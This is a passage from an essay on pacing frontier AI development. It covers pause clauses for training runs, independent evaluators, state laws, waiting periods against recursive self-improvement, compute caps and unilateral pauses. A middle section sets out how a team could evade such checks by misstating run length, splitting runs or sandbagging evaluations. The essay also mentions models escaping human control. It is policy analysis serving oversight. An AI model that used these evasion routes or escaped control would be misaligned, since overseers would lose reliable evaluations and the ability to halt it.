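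A team whose model scores 51% will be tempted to say the real limit is 60%, much as Liang's students carried on after narrowly missing a minimum. The company should therefore stop work at the lower figure rather than treat it as a warning. Anthropic's first policy had such a margin, which Anthropic dropped because nobody could set it precisely, but even a rough margin would catch more models than none.

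### Who decides when the result is unclear

As at CERN, the people who want the result shouldn't decide whether to continue, and neither should anyone else who would gain from finishing. In a company that pays its staff partly in shares, almost everyone gains from a successful launch, including the safety team, so the company would have to pay the deciders differently or bring in outsiders.

The people deciding whether to continue will seldom get a clear answer about the danger. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project, worries that risk assessments won't produce strong evidence of danger even when the danger is high. If the people who want to stop have to prove the danger, they will usually lose. OpenAI's alarms put the burden of proof on the team instead. A company could do the same for a whole training run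 by requiring permission to continue, so that a late test, a split vote or an unanswered email would halt the run.

People will accept a halt more easily if they know what would end it. Without written conditions for resuming, a halt can drag on, as the flu researchers' did, and staff who expect that will resist stopping. There is also a risk that a company will restart whenever it feels ready. Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), but Anthropic itself decides whether it is satisfied. A commitment would be better if it named a test result or a working safeguard that someone else can check.

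### Slow changes and cheap halts

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before it released the first model the standard applied to. If Anthropic had been required to give 180 days' notice before weakening any commitment, that change would have taken effect on November 10, more than five months after the release. The pause rule that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 would have stayed in force until August 23.

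The notice required to weaken a rule has to be longer than the period in which being close to a breakthrough sways people. In the example of steep discounting, the team began to prefer its result to safety five months before the result was due. With six months' notice, it would have had to propose a weaker rule while it still preferred safety. A drawback is that the company would also have to wait six months to loosen a rule it had made too strict by mistake, though it could tighten rules immediately.

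The team should also lose as little as possible by stopping. Even if it can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, its chips may go to another project and another team may get the credit. The company can reserve the chips and keep a sealed, dated record of what the team had achieved. These steps would help much less if the team still got bonuses for finishing on time.

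A pause is also easier to accept if researchers have other work to do. Constantin reports that Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Researchers who joined to build models may not consider this a fair exchange, but they will probably mind a pause less than if they had nothing to do.

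### A model clause

A company could combine these choices in a clause like this:

> A frontier training run may begin, and may pass 50%, 80% and 95% of its planned computing, only with written clearance from the safety panel. Panel members must not report to the training team or gain financially from a launch. Before the run begins, the company publishes an action level set below the capability threshold. The panel clears the run if results from tests for dangerous capabilities, including their margin of error, fall below the action level, or if the safeguards required at the capability threshold are already working. Otherwise the team saves a checkpoint, halts the run, and uses the checkpoint only for tests the panel has approved. The run resumes when it meets either condition. The panel rules within 14 days of receiving new evidence and publishes its reasons. Nobody loses pay, credit or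 reserved computing because of a halt. Any change that weakens this clause takes effect 180 days after publication.

At the start of a run, the panel would have to test the company's latest existing model and add a forecast. Without the alternative condition about safeguards, a company whose models had passed the action level could never train again.

### A run that is 95% complete

Suppose a run should take 60 days, and the company has set its action level at 50% of hacking tasks. On day 57 the run reaches the 95% mark. The panel tries the model on 400 tasks, and it solves 48% of them. The usual margin of error for a share p of n tasks is

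1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here is about 5 points. The true figure could therefore be anything from 43% to 53%. The security that the policy requires at the threshold isn't ready either, so the panel can't clear the run, and the team halts with three days to go.

The head of training still has reasons to finish the model. The company has paid for the chips, but the clause keeps them reserved for her. She would rather test the finished model, but the panel doesn't yet know whether it is safe to finish. She points out that nobody outside the company can use the model, but somebody could steal it, and it will be more valuable to a thief in three days. She can also present the calculation that favours finishing, this time to people who gain nothing by accepting it.

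The panel needs a larger test to get a clearer answer. With 4,500 tasks, the margin of error would shrink to about 1.5 points. If the model still solved 48%, the top of the range would be 49.5% and the run could resume. If it solved 51%, the team would have to wait for the security work. Writing thousands of good hacking tasks could take weeks, so the company should have them ready beforehand. A larger test reduces only the uncertainty from having too few tasks. If the tasks are a poor imitation of real hacking, the panel will still have to use its judgement.

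The halt may turn out to have been unnecessary, in which case the team will have lost two weeks. A company that can't tolerate this now and then shouldn't adopt the clause.

### How a determined team could get round it

The easiest way for a team to get around the commitment is to overstate the planned length of its run. If it announces a 64-day run and stops on day 60, it never reaches the 95% mark. The company could close this gap by requiring another clearance before anyone uses the finished model. But the team could also split its work into several runs, each too small to count as "frontier", or end pretraining early and label the rest as later training.

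The tests leave more room for avoiding the action level. A model often does better with good tools and careful instructions, so a training team that helps set up the evaluation can lower the score by not trying very hard. The company could also replace the tasks with harder ones between runs, so that hardly any model would reach the action level even though it was still 50%. To prevent both, the panel needs its own engineers and a say in changes to the tests.

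The company also appoints the panel, so it can choose agreeable members or leave the panel short of staff. Management could publish a weaker clause 180 days before it expects to need one, because the notice period only prevents changes made in the last days of a run. And the team could carry on past the mark if nobody outside would find out.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider has a better chance of finding out whether a company is keeping its commitment if they work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

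Six people from METR began this work at Anthropic in October 2026, with company equipment, a workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic states in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Such evaluators would therefore meet the model clause's test for panel members better than almost anyone on the staff.

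The evaluators have less power than a panel, though. Anthropic can't veto METR's published conclusions (Boero 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove sensitive details. METR may then disclose that Anthropic removed material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. When Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from the November assessment, readers knew that evidence was missing but had to take METR's word for what it contained.

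The published arrangement doesn't give METR the power to stop a run. If the team in the example continued past day 57, the evaluators could object immediately inside the company, but a public report might not appear until weeks after the model was finished. Unlike a bank supervisor, who can call on a regulator with legal powers, METR is a nonprofit with an agreement. Amodei wants the government to be able to use a defined procedure to block internal training as well as releases when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland expects "many huge problems" with this but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

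### What state law can enforce

The United States has no such federal law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that put the model clause in its framework could therefore face a fine for training past the 95% mark without clearance. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It doesn't have to give advance notice, so it could still weaken the clause in the last week of a run.

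A company can also leave its promises out of the document that the state enforces. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework, and the company addresses the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Anyone who relies on a pause condition should check whether it is in a document that the state enforces.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the news site The Paypers, it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check whether a panel had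 cleared each mark, though perhaps not until months afterwards.

None of the three laws sets a pause condition of its own, and the fines are small. Experts thought OpenAI had spent several times the amount of the fines on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A company close to a valuable result would hardly stop to save $1 million, although it might worry about publicity or later lawsuits. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from liability for harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points. Neither he nor Amodei thinks liability is enough without regulation.

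### Would a company keep such a rule?

Anthropic's first pause rule lasted 29 months, which is good reason to think companies will abandon a rigid rule once it starts to hurt them. Anthropic now argues that it can't specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will need. Its policy instead asks for strong arguments for safety. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument.

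The model clause is strict about procedure but fairly flexible otherwise. The company can improve its tests and safeguards between runs, but once a run has started, it can't treat an unclear result as permission to continue. The clause should be easier to keep than Anthropic's original rule, which could have required safeguards that no single company was able to build.

The clause would fail in the same way if the safeguards it requires were unachievable. A halt could then never end, and management would eventually cancel the rule. The six-month notice period can't prevent this, but it gives staff, customers and regulators time to object, and it keeps management from cancelling the rule just to finish a run that is three days from completion.

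### Waiting periods

A waiting period takes much less judgement to apply. After training a model, a company must wait a fixed time before using it to improve later ones. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. Amodei suggests a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could extend it.

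Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for any of its own models that advances the frontier. Constantin reports that Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might get longer. According to The Straits Times, the gap between 14 and 60 days shows the pressure on companies to keep up in the race. The gap needn't be hypocritical, since a company that waits 90 days alone gives up much more than one whose rivals have to wait too.

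The rule suits a team that has just had a breakthrough because nobody has to decide whether the model is dangerous. The wait also begins after the team has its result, so the team only has to postpone the next one. People tend to ease off after a milestone, as the café customers did after their free coffee.

Because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, they lose less than the full period. Suppose a new model would make research 50% faster. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 14 ÷ 1.5, or about 9.3 days, with the new one, so the wait costs 4.7 days of progress. The company pays this again with every new model, and it pays more as the models become more useful. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the total:

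| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are very uncertain. The 14-day estimate assumes the rule lasts throughout the period of fastest progress. The longer estimate assumes it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The AI Futures Project would prefer an even longer period. Westover proposes six months, and *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests perhaps nine.

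A team that wanted to start before the waiting period ended could argue about when training ended or whether the model advances the frontier. It could release ten small updates and say that none of them advances the frontier. It could also use a checkpoint from just before the end of training. A careful rule would count the days from the last change to the model and cover checkpoints as well. Even so, a waiting period can't stop a dangerous training run or prevent theft of the model.

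### Limits on research computing

The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computing power companies use to make their models more capable than rely on case-by-case safety judgements. Under such judgements, a company would have to halt unless it convinced outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a highly capable model is safe, and Westover expects auditors to approve dangerous work because there is so much pressure to continue.

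Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job on their chips, sort them into capabilities research and other uses, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and moves most of the difference to serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI progress, by a year.

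A cap avoids the hardest part of stopping near a breakthrough, because it applies every day and never requires a team to give up a result that seems close. For the same reason, it can't replace a pause condition. The head of training could stay within the cap and finish her run, no matter how badly the model did in its safety tests.

Larsen and Dean accept that they can't define capabilities research precisely, and a team near its limit would have a strong reason to call its work something else. Lifland and colleagues proposed a partial answer in August. Companies would reserve, for example, 70% of their computing for customers and 25% for safety work, and would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. That would leave 5% for everything else, and a team would be reluctant to hide a valuable discovery in work that its rivals could read.

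The group's preference is only for now. In the same August proposal, its best guess at the ideal system was a limit on total risk enforced by outside assessors, which would take longer to prepare. Amodei puts more weight on blocking models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Westover's warning about pressure to continue applies most strongly to auditors who have to judge a nearly finished model. But his argument assumes that governments or companies can agree on a cap, and no leading company appears to have accepted one.

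### Does one company's restraint only help its rivals?

Anthropic's worry about stopping alone applies to the model clause too, although the loss depends on how long the halt lasts. A two-week halt would use up little of a lead of several months, but six months of security work could use up all of it.

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) extends this worry to stopping in general. SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") is his name for the view that safety-minded companies must stop whatever their rivals do, and that their employees should quit. Alexander would most like a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasts, use the time for alignment research, and release their AI at the last possible moment before the others catch up. He calls this Plan C. A company that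 had already dropped out of the race couldn't follow it, because it would have no lead.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its capability research and defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams. It moves people to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If others don't follow, the company resumes training.

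An invented example shows how much the last condition matters. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, one reader imagined a company that thinks AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if the company builds it quickly, and 60% if somebody else does. Suppose a joint pause would raise the chance to 95%, and others will join with probability p. If the company stops for good, the chance of a good outcome is 60 + 35p (in per cent), which is above 80 only if p is more than about 57%. Now suppose the company resumes if nobody joins, and losing a little of its lead has lowered the chance from 80% to 78%. The chance of a good outcome is then 78 + 17p, and the pause is worth trying if p is more than about 12%.

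The calculation depends on the company's opinion of itself, and each of its rivals may believe that it is the careful one. Irving also argues that keeping a conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about how others are responding, which companies rarely do. A company could reduce the ambiguity by writing the condition down first. For example, it might promise to resume after 60 days unless two named rivals had announced a matching halt and let auditors confirm it. The auditors could check computing figures like those Larsen and Dean propose. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

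Restraint may also help foreign rivals less than it seems to. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing. This is a good argument about companies that are behind, but it has little bearing on OpenAI and Anthropic, which are nearly level with each other.

Plan C has a problem with timing. Alexander wants the pause to come on the brink of superintelligence so that alignment researchers can work with very advanced models, which would be an advantage. But by then the staff would feel closer than ever to the biggest result of their careers, with competitors just behind. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the plan amounts in practice to racing. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the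 AI Race*, Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to agree on a pause.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that people should prepare for a global pause to fail, but he expects reasonable calls to stop now to help even then. Westover adds that a company that gives something up to pause today is easier to believe than one that promises to stop later. Early halts would also give companies practice, which is partly why Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait. A company that intends to stop just before superintelligence could first test whether it can stop an ordinary run with three days left.
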